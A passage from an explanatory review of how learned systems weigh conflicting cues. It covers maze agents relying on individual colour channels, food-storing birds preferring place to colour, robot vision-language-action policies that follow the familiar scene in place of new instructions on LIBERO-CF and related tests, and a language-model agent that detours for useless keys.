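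A preference for colour over shape cannot explain the green result, because an agent that prefers yellow objects should take the yellow gem whether the other object is red or green.

### Red, green and blue channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agent receives colour. Its picture consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue. The network can therefore find a yellow line by looking for a bright line in either the red or the green channel, without anything like a concept of yellow. Both channels work equally well in training.

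The consequences are easiest to see on a black background, where a yellow line appears only in the red and green channels. The table shows what an agent would see if it relied entirely on one of these two channels.

| Objects in the test | Agent relying on the red channel | Agent relying on the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | Both, with the line exactly as in training | Only the gem |
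| Green line, yellow gem | Only the gem | Both, with the line exactly as in training |
| Red line, green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

If an agent that relies on the green channel is offered a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem, and an observer would conclude that it prefers colour to shape. If it is offered a green line and a yellow gem, it goes to the line, because that line looks identical in the green channel to the one it was trained on. The same observer would then conclude that it prefers shape to colour. The agent used the same method both times, and only the line's visibility in the green channel changed.

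The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were spread unevenly over the three channels. The researchers suspected that this was why a red line and a green line had given such different results, so they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The two results were then much more alike. When the researchers offered a red line and a green line together, the agents divided roughly evenly between those that preferred red and those that preferred green. Many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they had learned to use both channels.

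If this account is right, an individual agent that prefers a green line to a red line probably relies on the green channel, so it should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, which it can hardly see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran a linear regression on the two preferences across the 100 agents and obtained an R² of 0.56, so the agents' preference between the two lines accounts for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line.

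That is good evidence for the channel account, but it leaves a lot unexplained, and the researchers had expected a closer fit. Both tests also include the red line, so anything that made red lines unattractive to some agents would produce a correlation, even if those agents did not rely on the green channel. A more direct test would blank one channel at a time and see which agents can no longer find the yellow line.

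Some agents do not fit this pattern. Agent-8894, named after its random seed, preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. It may have learned to value the line's shape more than any colour, with a weaker preference for green.

The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which only the red channel showed. They expected all of these agents to generalise in the same way, but given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each. This split is harder to explain than the earlier result, because an agent looking only at the red channel would see its familiar line next to an unfamiliar gem and have no reason to prefer the gem.

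Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not know how to explain this. One possible clue is that, in other tests of the same group, agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time. They seemed to avoid the green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated those lines as walls. A yellow line is also bright in the green channel, so some agents may have avoided it for the same reason. If so, these agents had learned from the green channel even though their goal never appeared in it.

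### One agent in five hundred

Finally, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three channels, so there were more ways to find the goal. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair.

One pair set colour against shape again, offering agents trained on a white line a choice between a white gem and a yellow line. Only one of the 512 agents, Agent-439, strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly competent. This nearly reverses the original result, in which most agents trained on a yellow line chose a yellow object over a red line. The channel account suggests that the results differ because a yellow line keeps two of the three channels that made the white line visible, while a red line keeps only one of the two that made the yellow line visible.

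Other agents were also unusual. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but it was strongly attracted to purple lines. Two agents that had trained on a white line did not prefer it to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another had no colour preference in any test and stayed competent throughout.

The researchers found these cases by searching a large set of results for anything odd, which will always turn up some flukes. One agent appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the preferences were so slight that the researchers attributed the cycle to chance. The larger deviations are not due to chance in testing, because with 1,000 mazes per pair, chance would rarely shift a score by more than about three percentage points.

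A rate of one in 512 is too low to detect in an ordinary experiment. A team that trained five agents would have about a 1% chance of including one like Agent-439. If a team happened to train only Agent-439, it would report a strong preference for colour that almost no other agent trained the same way shares.

Ritter and colleagues had also found that seeds affect such preferences. They trained 15 image classifiers that differed only in their seed and reached almost identical accuracy. On the psychology photographs, the networks chose the shape match in 62.8% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. All 15 networks favoured shape, and the seed changed only how strongly they did so, whereas in the mazes it could change which object the agent went to.

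### Why "the agent prefers colour" is a poor description

Langosco and colleagues reported their agent's behaviour correctly, but "it prefers colour to shape" is unreliable as a general description for predicting other behaviour. It implies that the gem will beat a green line as easily as a red one, which was not true for many agents. It also implies that agents trained on a white line will choose a white gem over a yellow line, but almost none did so strongly. Finally, it attributes the preference to the training procedure, although the preference varied from one agent to the next, an example of the underspecification described in the first section.

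The description fails partly because it uses the experimenter's categories. A red line and a green line seem equally good for separating shape from colour because a person sees both as "not yellow". But in a network that relies on the green channel, the green line is equivalent to the trained goal, while the red line is almost invisible. A more awkward description, that the network goes to whatever is bright in the green channel, and to a line if there is a choice, predicts its choices in both the red and green tests.

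Colour does not always beat shape in mazes. Brown and Young found that shape usually outweighed colour in their study of over 100 maze training pipelines. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their small mazes may not have been varied enough for agents to learn anything more meaningful than a colour channel. They expect agents trained in richer environments to show real preferences between colour and shape. Pure colours are also rare in photographs, so a single channel would seldom identify an object as cleanly as it did in their mazes.

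### Colour against place in birds

Biologists studying animal memory have used the same design to put an object's colour in conflict with its location. Their interest came from some tits, chickadees and jays, which hide surplus seeds and nuts over a wide area and retrieve them later, in some species after several months. A single bird may hide thousands of items.

Healy (2022), in *Adding the neuro to cognition*, reviews the research that followed. Food-storing birds have a larger hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, than related birds that do not store food, so researchers expected storers to remember places better. In direct comparisons, storers often did slightly better, but the difference was seldom statistically significant. The most obvious difference appeared when experimenters put colour and place cues in conflict, and storers relied much more on place than non-storers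 did.

David Brodbeck's feeder experiments, published in 1994, are an early example. He compared black-capped chickadees, which store food, with dark-eyed juncos, which do not. A bird found food in one of several feeders that all looked different, and later returned to find it again. Before some return visits, Brodbeck moved the feeders so that one stood in the part of the room where the food had been, another was in the old position relative to the other feeders, and a third had the original feeder's colour. The chickadees tended to look first in the old part of the room, then at the old position among the feeders, then at the old colour. The juncos gave the three cues about equal weight.

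The order of the looks can distinguish between two states of memory that the first look alone cannot. A chickadee that went to the old place first might never have noticed the colour of the feeder, or it might have remembered the colour but trusted the place more.

A bird's later looks can show whether it remembered the colour. If there are four feeders and the first is empty, a bird that has no memory of the colour and searches at random will pick the feeder with the old colour next about one time in three. If birds do so much more often, they must have remembered the colour while they were looking elsewhere. When birds follow a third cue on their second look, as the chickadees did with position, memory for colour can only be tested on the third look, when a random choice would be right half of the time.

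Later looks need careful interpretation because the bird has just learned that its best guess was wrong. It may simply try the nearest feeder, so the experimenter has to vary which feeder is nearest.

The artificial agents in this section, Hill and colleagues' agent and those in the five-by-five mazes, never made a second choice because the episode ended at the first object they touched. An agent that always went to the gem may have learned nothing about lines, or it may have ranked the line second. An experimenter could test this by removing the first object after the touch and letting the episode continue. But touching an object had always ended the episode in training, so an agent might behave strangely afterwards for that reason alone.

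#### When the preference changes

For a time, the bird results seemed to reflect a difference between species, with food-storing birds attending to place because their way of life depends on it. In the usual test, a bird finds food once and then has to choose between the old place and the old colour. Healy and Patton (2022), in *It Began in Ponds and Rivers*, describe a typical result. Marsh tits and jays, which store food, preferred the old place, while blue tits and jackdaws, which do not, had no preference.

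Great tits do not store food either, and in one-trial tests they prefer colour. In *Preference for spatial cues in a non-storing songbird species*, Hodgson and Healy (2005) gave them more experience by letting them find food in the same place on ten visits in a row, always under a cloth flap of the same colour. The birds then had to choose between the old place with a flap of a new colour and a new place with a flap of the old colour. They overwhelmingly chose the old place. Hodgson and Healy concluded that the preference depends on the kind of task rather than on the species.

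Mountain chickadees are an exception in the opposite direction. They store food, but Healy reports that they preferred colour to place in a task where they had to learn which cue went with food. So each preference occurs in both storers and non-storers.

After ten visits, the great tits favoured place over the colour of the flap, although both had been equally reliable. Healy and Patton point out that places are very often more stable than visual cues such as colours. A bird may therefore have reason to trust a place that has proved good several times. The comparison with one-trial tests is imperfect, however, because the two kinds of task differ in more than the number of visits.

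An apparent preference can also come from what an animal is able to see. Healy and Patton describe an experiment in which zebrafish readily learned to use colours but failed to learn shapes until the experimenters made the shapes much larger. With only the small shapes, a researcher might have concluded that zebrafish care about colour and ignore shape. The vanishing lines in the maze similarly exaggerated the agent's preference for yellow.

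Early experience also affects which cues an animal relies on. Researchers in Italy and Germany once disagreed over whether homing pigeons navigate mainly by smell or by the Earth's magnetic field. The Italian pigeons lived in rooftop lofts exposed to the wind, while those in Frankfurt lived in enclosed garden lofts. Pigeons raised in Frankfurt in Italian-style lofts relied more on smell than on magnetism, unlike pigeons raised there in the usual lofts.

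## Written instruction against familiar scene

The birds and most of the maze agents had to learn from past rewards what to look for. A robot that takes written instructions is told which object to find at the start of every trial, so its task should be easier. But it may still respond to the scene instead of the instruction if a certain arrangement of objects always came with the same instruction in training.

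### How a scene comes to predict the task

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images, an instruction such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", and usually a reading of the robot's own position. It returns a short series of movements. After the robot carries them out, the cycle repeats with new images and the same instruction. In the simulated tests below, each movement is encoded as seven numbers that specify how to shift and rotate the gripper and whether to open or close it.

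Developers usually build a VLA on a network already trained on pictures and text, so it contains some information about what milk looks like before it controls an arm. They then train it on recorded robot demonstrations and often fine-tune it (train it further) on demonstrations from the setting where it will work.

The way people record demonstrations makes the scene a correlate of the instruction. They typically steer the robot remotely, which is slow, so it is convenient to lay out a table for one task, record that task many times and move on. Fang and colleagues observe that datasets often cover only a few of the tasks that a scene allows. A table with a basket and six groceries allows at least six tasks, one for each item. If every demonstration at that table moves the soup, a picture of the table is enough to predict the movement without the word "soup".

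Fang and colleagues describe the resulting conflict with Bayes' rule. For an image *o*, an instruction *ℓ* and an action *a*,

*P*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *o*) · *P*(*ℓ* | *a*, *o*).

Here *P*(*a* | *o*) is the probability of the action given the image alone, and *P*(*ℓ* | *a*, *o*) measures how well the instruction fits that action in that scene. Suppose the image alone makes a reach for the soup 99 times as likely as a reach for the milk, and the instruction "pick up the milk" fits a reach for the milk 20 times as well as it fits a reach for the soup. The robot will still reach for the soup about five times as often as for the milk (99/20 ≈ 5). The example shows how an instruction can make the requested action more likely without making it the most likely one, though the numbers are invented and a VLA does not compute the two factors separately.

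### What a high LIBERO score shows

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm with one camera on the scene and another on its wrist. Researchers commonly use four suites of ten tasks. The Spatial suite varies how the objects are arranged, and the Object suite varies which object the robot must pick up. The Goal suite varies what the robot must do in a single fixed scene, and the Long suite contains tasks with several stages. Developers fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of these tasks and test it on the same tasks, so the standard test never combines a familiar scene with a new request.

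Fang and colleagues tested three policies with and without the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT is the largest, with 7 billion parameters. π0 has 3 billion, and π0.5 is an improved version of π0 whose training also included data from outside robotics. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
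| OpenVLA-OFT | removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0 | given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0.5 | given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 still completed more than half of the trials in every suite except Goal. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, and there both policies' success rates fell to about 10%, the rate a robot would get by doing the same task every time.

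A high score in the Goal suite therefore shows that the instruction affects behaviour, because the scene can't indicate which of the ten tasks to do. But the policy may not understand the sentence, since it could treat each of the ten fixed sentences as an arbitrary code for a task. Jiang and colleagues replaced object names with random nouns, so an instruction about butter and a basket could become "pick up the volcano and place it in the umbrella". π0.5 still succeeded in 81.5% of Goal trials, down from 98.0% with the original wording, perhaps because the remaining words were often enough to identify the task.

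In the Object suite, the same change lowered π0.5's score only from 98.2% to 96.6%. This test is imperfect because the researchers' list of words to replace left out some of the groceries, including milk and ketchup. But OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% in this suite without any instruction, and together the two results show that a near-perfect score here is poor evidence that a policy follows instructions.

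π0 seems to be an exception, since it lost most of its performance without the instruction even where the scene determined the task. But an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, and it may disrupt the robot's movements in general. The drop therefore doesn't show that π0 had been using the words to choose an object. A better test is to give the policy a normal instruction that asks for something else.

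### New requests in old scenes

Fang and colleagues built such a test, LIBERO-CF, where CF stands for "counterfactual". It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts and asks for other things that the robot could do there. The benchmark has 50 tasks in four suites:

- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for an object that was previously only part of the background.
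- CF-Long (10 tasks) asks for longer sequences of actions with new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) involves objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

The researchers ran each task 50 times, for a total of 2,500 trials per policy. They recorded whether the gripper touched the object and whether the robot completed the task. Each measure has a "faithful" score, which counts the object or task in the instruction, and a "biased" score, which counts the one that went with the scene in training. The table gives percentages averaged over the four suites. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned X-VLA, a smaller policy, themselves and used published versions of the other three.

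| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched usual object | Completed requested task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

On average, all four policies touched the usual object more often than the requested one. OpenVLA-OFT followed the scene almost completely, completing the requested task in about ten of 2,500 trials (0.4%). It still performed the old task competently in most trials, so it had not lost its skill.

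Some of the requested objects were new to the robot or had appeared only in the background, so contact with an object is a fairer measure of the robot's choice than task completion. By that measure, results vary widely between suites. Each cell below gives contact with the requested object, then with the usual one.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 6.8 / 84.7 | 70.9 / 37.1 | 39.3 / 61.3 |
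| CF-Object | 2.0 / 99.6 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 11.4 / 68.8 |
| CF-Long | 4.0 / 62.9 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 51.6 / 58.4 |
| CF-OOD | 6.0 / 87.3 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 |

π0 usually touched the requested object in CF-Spatial but hardly ever did in CF-Object. X-VLA varied even more. In CF-Long it touched the requested object in about 98% of trials and completed the requested task in 47.6%, compared with 9.1% for the usual task. In CF-Object it touched the requested object in only 1.4%. A policy fine-tuned on LIBERO can therefore follow a new instruction in a familiar scene, at least for some tasks.

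#### Why the percentages can exceed 100

Some pairs in the table add up to more than 100% because a trial in which the gripper touches both objects counts towards both scores. The sums also show how often this must have happened. If *F* and *B* are the percentages of trials with contact with the requested and the usual object, and *N* is the percentage with neither, then

percentage touching both = *F* + *B* + *N* − 100.

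For π0 in CF-Spatial, *F* + *B* is 108.0%, so it touched both objects in at least 8.0% of trials, and in more if it sometimes touched neither. π0.5 touched both in at least 10.0% of CF-Long trials. In CF-Object, π0's sum is only 65.4%, so it touched neither object in at least 34.6% of trials.

A robot that touches both objects may have corrected a mistake, or it may have brushed against one object on its way to the other. The contact scores don't distinguish these cases. In CoinRun, the invisible coin provided an estimate of accidental contact, but Fang and colleagues don't estimate how often a gripper would touch the requested object by accident. A contact rate of 2% or 5% may therefore not reflect any instruction following.

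#### Taking the familiar object away

Fang and colleagues removed the usual target in some trials, which were mentioned earlier as evidence of competition. These trials used the CF-Spatial scenes and instructions. The table gives the results for each policy.

| Policy | Contact, usual object present | Contact, usual object removed | Completion, usual object present | Completion, usual object removed |
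|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 | 31.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| π0 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 | 68.5 | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 | 64.4 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

All three policies improved on both measures, and average completion doubled. Removing the competing object may have helped directly, but it also made the scene look less like the one in training, which could have weakened the habit tied to the scene as a whole.

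OpenVLA-OFT still missed the requested object in about two thirds of trials after the usual object was removed, so competition from a visible object can't fully explain its failures. The arm may have gone to where the usual object used to be, as several policies did when Zhang and colleagues swapped objects. Or OpenVLA-OFT may have been unable to connect the instruction with an object it had never needed to pick up.

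Fang and colleagues also plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 trials of CF-Spatial tasks under different instructions. With the usual instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the usual object. With no instruction, most were still around that object. With a new instruction, they spread over both the usual object and the requested one. The new instruction therefore changed π0.5's behavior but did not reliably direct it to the requested object.

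### Twenty demonstrations against one

Scene and task are almost perfectly correlated in LIBERO, but real datasets may contain exceptions. Fang and colleagues created a milder imbalance on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and, in most scenes, one demonstration of each of two alternative tasks. Then they gave each instruction ten times, moving the objects between trials. The table shows what the robot tried to do in four of the scenes, whether or not it succeeded.

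| Usual task | New instruction | Tried new task | Tried usual task | Tried something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Coke | Pick up the Sprite | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the Coke | Pick up the Fanta | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Pick up the tape | Pick up the mustard | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Pick up the tape | Pick up the Pringles | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick up the middle cup | Pick up the left cup | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Pick up the middle cup | Pick up the right cup | 3 | 7 | 0 |
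| Apple on the tray, then banana | Banana on the tray, then apple | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Apple on the tray, then banana | Apple on the tray | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The robot nearly always chose the correct drink, although it had seen the usual task 20 times as often. With three identical cups, it mostly took the middle one whatever the instruction. It may have favored the middle cup despite understanding "left" and "right", or it may not have understood the words and defaulted to the usual task.

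The robot failed differently in the apple trials. In eight of ten, it put the apple on the tray as instructed but then added the banana, because the banana had always come next in training. A score based only on the first object would have counted those eight trials as correct.

With only ten trials per instruction, a robot that picks the correct can every time could still have a true error rate of about 25%. But chance can't easily explain the difference between 19 correct choices out of 20 with the drinks and 5 out of 20 with the cups.

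### Four policies and a changed target

LIBERO-CF mixes several kinds of new request, some involving unfamiliar objects. Jiang and colleagues used a narrower test that changes only the object named in the instruction. Each scene in the LIBERO Object suite contains a basket and six groceries, one of which is the usual target. The researchers replaced the target's name with that of each other grocery in turn. All the groceries were visible, within reach and present in the training data, so the robot did not need to handle anything new.

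They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. A world-action model learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. One might expect this to help, since predicting the milk in the basket would give the model a more explicit goal. The researchers also tested the two VLAs on real robots in six scenes. They counted an approach when the robot clearly committed to an object, and a completion when it finished the task. The figures are percentages of trials.

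| Policy | Setting | Approached requested object | Completed requested task | Approached usual object | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5 | real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
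| GR00T N1.7 | real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

In simulation, the models went to the object that the instruction no longer requested in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The two world-action models, which predict future images, did no better than the VLAs. Failures were about as frequent on real robots, so they are not an artefact of simulated images.

The result for π0.5 agrees well with LIBERO-CF, where the model touched the requested object in 11.4% of CF-Object trials. Jiang and colleagues measured how often the arm approached the usual object (86.5%), while Fang and colleagues measured how often it made contact (68.8%). Some of the difference may come from approaches that missed the object.

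π0.5 approached either the usual object or the requested one in 99.5% of trials, so it almost never went to any of the other four groceries. In the small share of trials where it left the usual object, it nearly always went to the requested one, whereas random choice would have led it there only about a fifth of the time. Some information about the requested object must therefore have affected its movements. Jiang and colleagues could also read the object's identity from the model's internal activity.

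### A cup in a shoebox

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), a report by the robotics company AgiBot on its world-action model of the same name. One part of the model predicts images of the near future from the current images and the instruction, and another computes the movements that would lead to them. The final stage of training used 30,000 hours of robot data. AgiBot then tested the model, without fine-tuning it for the test tasks, in scenes and with individual objects that were not in the training data.

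Three of the tests set the instruction against another cue. In one, the robot started reaching for a cup, and the experimenters changed the instruction to name a cup of another colour, then changed it again when the gripper was close to the second cup. Each time, the robot kept moving towards the old target at first, then changed course, and it grasped the last cup named. In another, the right arm had reached a green cup when a new instruction told the left arm to take an orange one. The right arm withdrew and the left arm completed the task. In the third, a cup stood beside a shoe and a shoebox, and the robot put the cup into the shoebox as instructed.

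These results conflict less with the LIBERO findings than they seem to, because the competing signals were different. In LIBERO, fine-tuning had linked a particular scene to a particular task. The shoebox scene was new to the robot, so no demonstration had taught it a usual task there. The instruction competed instead with a general convention that shoes, not cups, belong in shoeboxes. *GE-Act 2.0* does not report a trial of that scene without an instruction, so it isn't clear that the robot had any contrary tendency to overcome.

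Changing the target creates a more convincing conflict, because the team had seen earlier, weaker versions of the model often continue towards the first object after the instruction changed. In training data, a gripper that has reached an object usually goes on to grasp it. But the instruction again conflicts with a movement already under way, so success does not show that the instruction would override a task learned for that scene.

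The other difference is the number of trials. *GE-Act 2.0* shows one trial of each conflict test, describes these trials as illustrative and gives no success rates. One successful trial can come from a policy that usually fails. π0.5 completed the requested task in 11.5% of Jiang and colleagues' simulated trials, and a video of one of those successes would also show it following the instruction.

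The same report contains a much larger test of whether the robot picks what the instruction describes. The team set up scenes in which several choices were equally possible, wrote 59 instructions, and ran each one five times on a real robot, making 295 trials. The robot reached only the object or container described in 83.1% of trials and completed the task in 72.9%. It did best when the instruction identified the target by kind, colour, shape or simple position, with at least 90% correct for each. When the instruction said something like "the second cup from the left", the robot was correct in 13.3% of pick-up trials and 26.7% of placing trials.

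The robot reached the right item in all 40 trials with eight different household items on the table. The instructions also said which arm to use, which may have ruled out items on the other side, but this can't account for a perfect score, so the model clearly can use an object's name to choose it. However, none of the items had usually been the target in the past, so the test measures how well the goal input works when little competes with it.

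| Test | What competed with the instruction | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF, by Fang and colleagues | the task that training had linked to the scene | 2,500 per policy |
| Changed target on real robots, by Jiang and colleagues | the object that usually went with the scene | percentages fit 120 per policy |
| Conflict tests in *GE-Act 2.0* | a movement under way, or a convention | one shown for each of three tests |
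| Choice tests in *GE-Act 2.0* | no usual target | 295 |

The AgiBot team came close to a direct comparison when they fine-tuned their model on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes things like the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. The model succeeded in 81.4% of the trials with altered language. But LIBERO-Plus rephrases the instruction without asking for a different task, so a model that followed the scene would still succeed. Running the fine-tuned model on LIBERO-CF would show whether it can still choose among objects after learning to associate a scene with a usual task. FastWAM and LingBot-VA give some reason for doubt, because they are also world-action models and failed that kind of test after training on LIBERO.

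### Keys that open nothing

In the robot experiments, researchers can inspect the demonstrations to see which scene went with which task. This is much harder with a large language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, control an agent in a grid of open squares and walls. Its prompt told it to reach a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text, one symbol per square, and chose one step at a time. The researchers did not train it on these grids.

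The distractor was a key, which the agent needed in one version of the task to open a locked door blocking the way to the goal. It reached the goal in every trial of that version. In another version there was no door, so the key was useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of trials, but it picked up the key in 17.0%. About 3% of its steps did not bring it closer to the goal by a shortest route. Of these, 75% led towards the key, though some would have done so by chance.

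A third version offered two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed over a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of about 100 trials. An agent with no preference between the routes would collect it in about 50%. But a language model may favour one side of a grid for other reasons, so the right comparison is how often it took the same route with the key removed. Arghal and colleagues ran the grids without the key but do not report that figure. They report instead that the paths with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average, which is hard to interpret because the model's choices are partly random and two runs on the same grid would also differ.

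On the grids with two routes, the agent reached the goal in 71.4% of trials with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference of about four trials that could easily be due to chance. Its performance also did not change significantly when the researchers mirrored or rotated other grids, or swapped the start and the goal. That makes it more likely that the detours were related to the key.

The behaviour resembles that of an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests, which kept collecting keys it could not use. But that agent had learned in an environment where its designers controlled how often keys led to reward, and nothing comparable is known about GPT-OSS-20B's training. Arghal and colleagues conjecture, though they did not test this, that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in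 the prompt.

A simpler possibility is that the prompt caused the detours. It explained what the symbols for the key and the door meant, and a model given these definitions may collect a key as a precaution, even though the grid it is shown has no door. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by replacing the key with an object that has an invented name and no history in games, while describing its use in the same words. If the detours continued, the prompt would be the more likely cause.

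## Whether a losing instruction is unread or overruled

A robot that picks up the soup after a request for the milk may never have received the word "milk". This could happen in LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters LIBERO's scenes and instructions. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, report that the benchmark's published code gave the robot the original instruction but scored it on the altered one, so even a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. They corrected the fault and ran a script that had the position of every object and carried out whatever instruction it received. The script succeeded in 90 of 100 trials on the altered Object tasks. π0.5 succeeded in only 11.0%, so most of its failures need another explanation.

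### Four separate claims

Even when the instruction reaches the robot, "the robot used it" can mean several things. Suppose the table is the same one as before, where every demonstration moved the soup, but the instruction now asks for a carton of milk that is also on the table.

| Claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The instruction affects behaviour | An unfamiliar sentence makes the arm clumsy, but the network keeps no record of which object it names |
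| The network represents the named object | Its activity differs between "milk" and "soup", but nothing connects "milk" with the carton in the image |
| The network links the name to the right object in the image | It locates the carton, but the arm goes to the soup |
| The instruction selects the action | The arm goes to where milk stood in training, although the carton is now elsewhere |

An instruction can therefore select an action even if the network never locates the object. Each claim needs its own test.

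### Random sentences and swapped nouns

Jiang and colleagues tested whether an instruction's wording affects the robot's behaviour at all. Besides swapping object names for random nouns, they replaced whole instructions with random sentences, such as "The hollow cloud is resting next to the wrench". They scored the robot on the original task each time. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent.

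| Suite | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Object | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 |
| Goal | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 |
| Long | 92.4 | 94.2 | 78.6 |

Random sentences lowered success in every suite for all four models tested, so π0.5 is sensitive to the words even where the scene alone determines the task. But replacing only the nouns with random ones barely lowered π0.5's success outside the Goal suite. In the other three suites, it seems to depend more on getting a familiar kind of sentence than on the object the sentence names. This isn't true of every model, since random nouns lowered FastWAM's score in the Spatial suite from 98.2% to 73.6%.

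Success rates miss changes that are too small to alter the outcome. To find these, Jiang and colleagues examined the movements while the network was still computing them. All four models start from random numbers and turn them into a short series of movements over several refinement steps, each of which passes through many layers. The researchers took the unfinished result after layer *l* of step *s* and put it straight through the model's own output stage. They call this an action lens. They then compared the prediction *â* under a changed instruction *q* with the prediction under the original instruction:

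*D*(*q*, *s*, *l*) = ‖*â*(*q*, *s*, *l*) − *â*(original, *s*, *l*)‖² / *d*.

Here *d* is the number of values in the prediction, so *D* is the mean squared difference. Both computations used the same images, robot position and random starting numbers, so only the instruction could cause a difference. Random sentences generally changed the prediction most, followed by the name of another object in the scene, then the name of an absent object. The data came from a single successful trial per model, so the order may differ for other tasks.

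*D* measures the size of a change but not its direction. If the milk is 10 cm to the left of the soup, an instruction that shifts the arm's predicted endpoint 3 cm to the left gives the same *D* as one that shifts it 3 cm upwards, although only the leftward shift brings the endpoint nearer to the milk.

### What a probe cannot show

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. Jiang and colleagues trained probes to identify the requested object from the activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They used 60 combinations of scene and request from LIBERO and 36 from real robots. Accuracy on held-out combinations was nearly perfect, even for fine-tuned models that mostly went to the wrong object.

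The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it may seem. They used activity at the positions of the instruction's words, and the instructions differed only in the object's name, so any lasting trace of the name would have let them succeed, whether or not the network connected it with anything in the image. The probes also did equally well before fine-tuning, so their accuracy can't show what fine-tuning changed.

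A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information. The experimenter trains the probe to pick out the name, but the layers that compute the movement may depend on other aspects of the same activity. One part of a network can also carry information that another part does not act on. In CoinRun, for example, the critic assigned a high value to the end wall, but the actor moved the agent straight through it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim to have found the cause of the failures.

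Another analysis did find an effect of fine-tuning. The researchers split the activity at the instruction's words into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation depended on the scene and how much on the requested object. After fine-tuning, all 12 depended more on the scene and less on the object, in every layer analysed from the second onwards. The requested object's name was still present but accounted for less of the activity.

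### Where the name directs attention

Attention lets each position in the network, such as a word or a patch of the image, take in information from other positions. If the word "milk" draws mainly on the patches that show the milk, the network has probably linked the name to the object. Jiang and colleagues show a case where this link fails. The request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the name stayed on the tomato sauce, which π0.5 then grasped.

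BBQ sauce may be an unrepresentative choice. Zhang and colleagues compared how strongly different names directed π0.5's attention to five groceries. For the soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, the object's own name had the strongest effect in all ten images. For the BBQ sauce, another name always had a stronger effect. In five scenes with a changed request, attention from the name to the requested object was 4.5 times the image average, while attention to the place of the scene's usual task was average. So π0.5's attention does not generally stay on the object from the scene's usual task.

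The total amount of attention to the instruction poorly predicts how much the instruction controls the arm. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the instruction supplied 26 to 28% of what π0.5's movement computation took in through attention on LIBERO, but only 9.7% on real robots. Yet the model rarely approached a newly requested object in either setting, and the rates were about the same.

### Copying activity from one run to another

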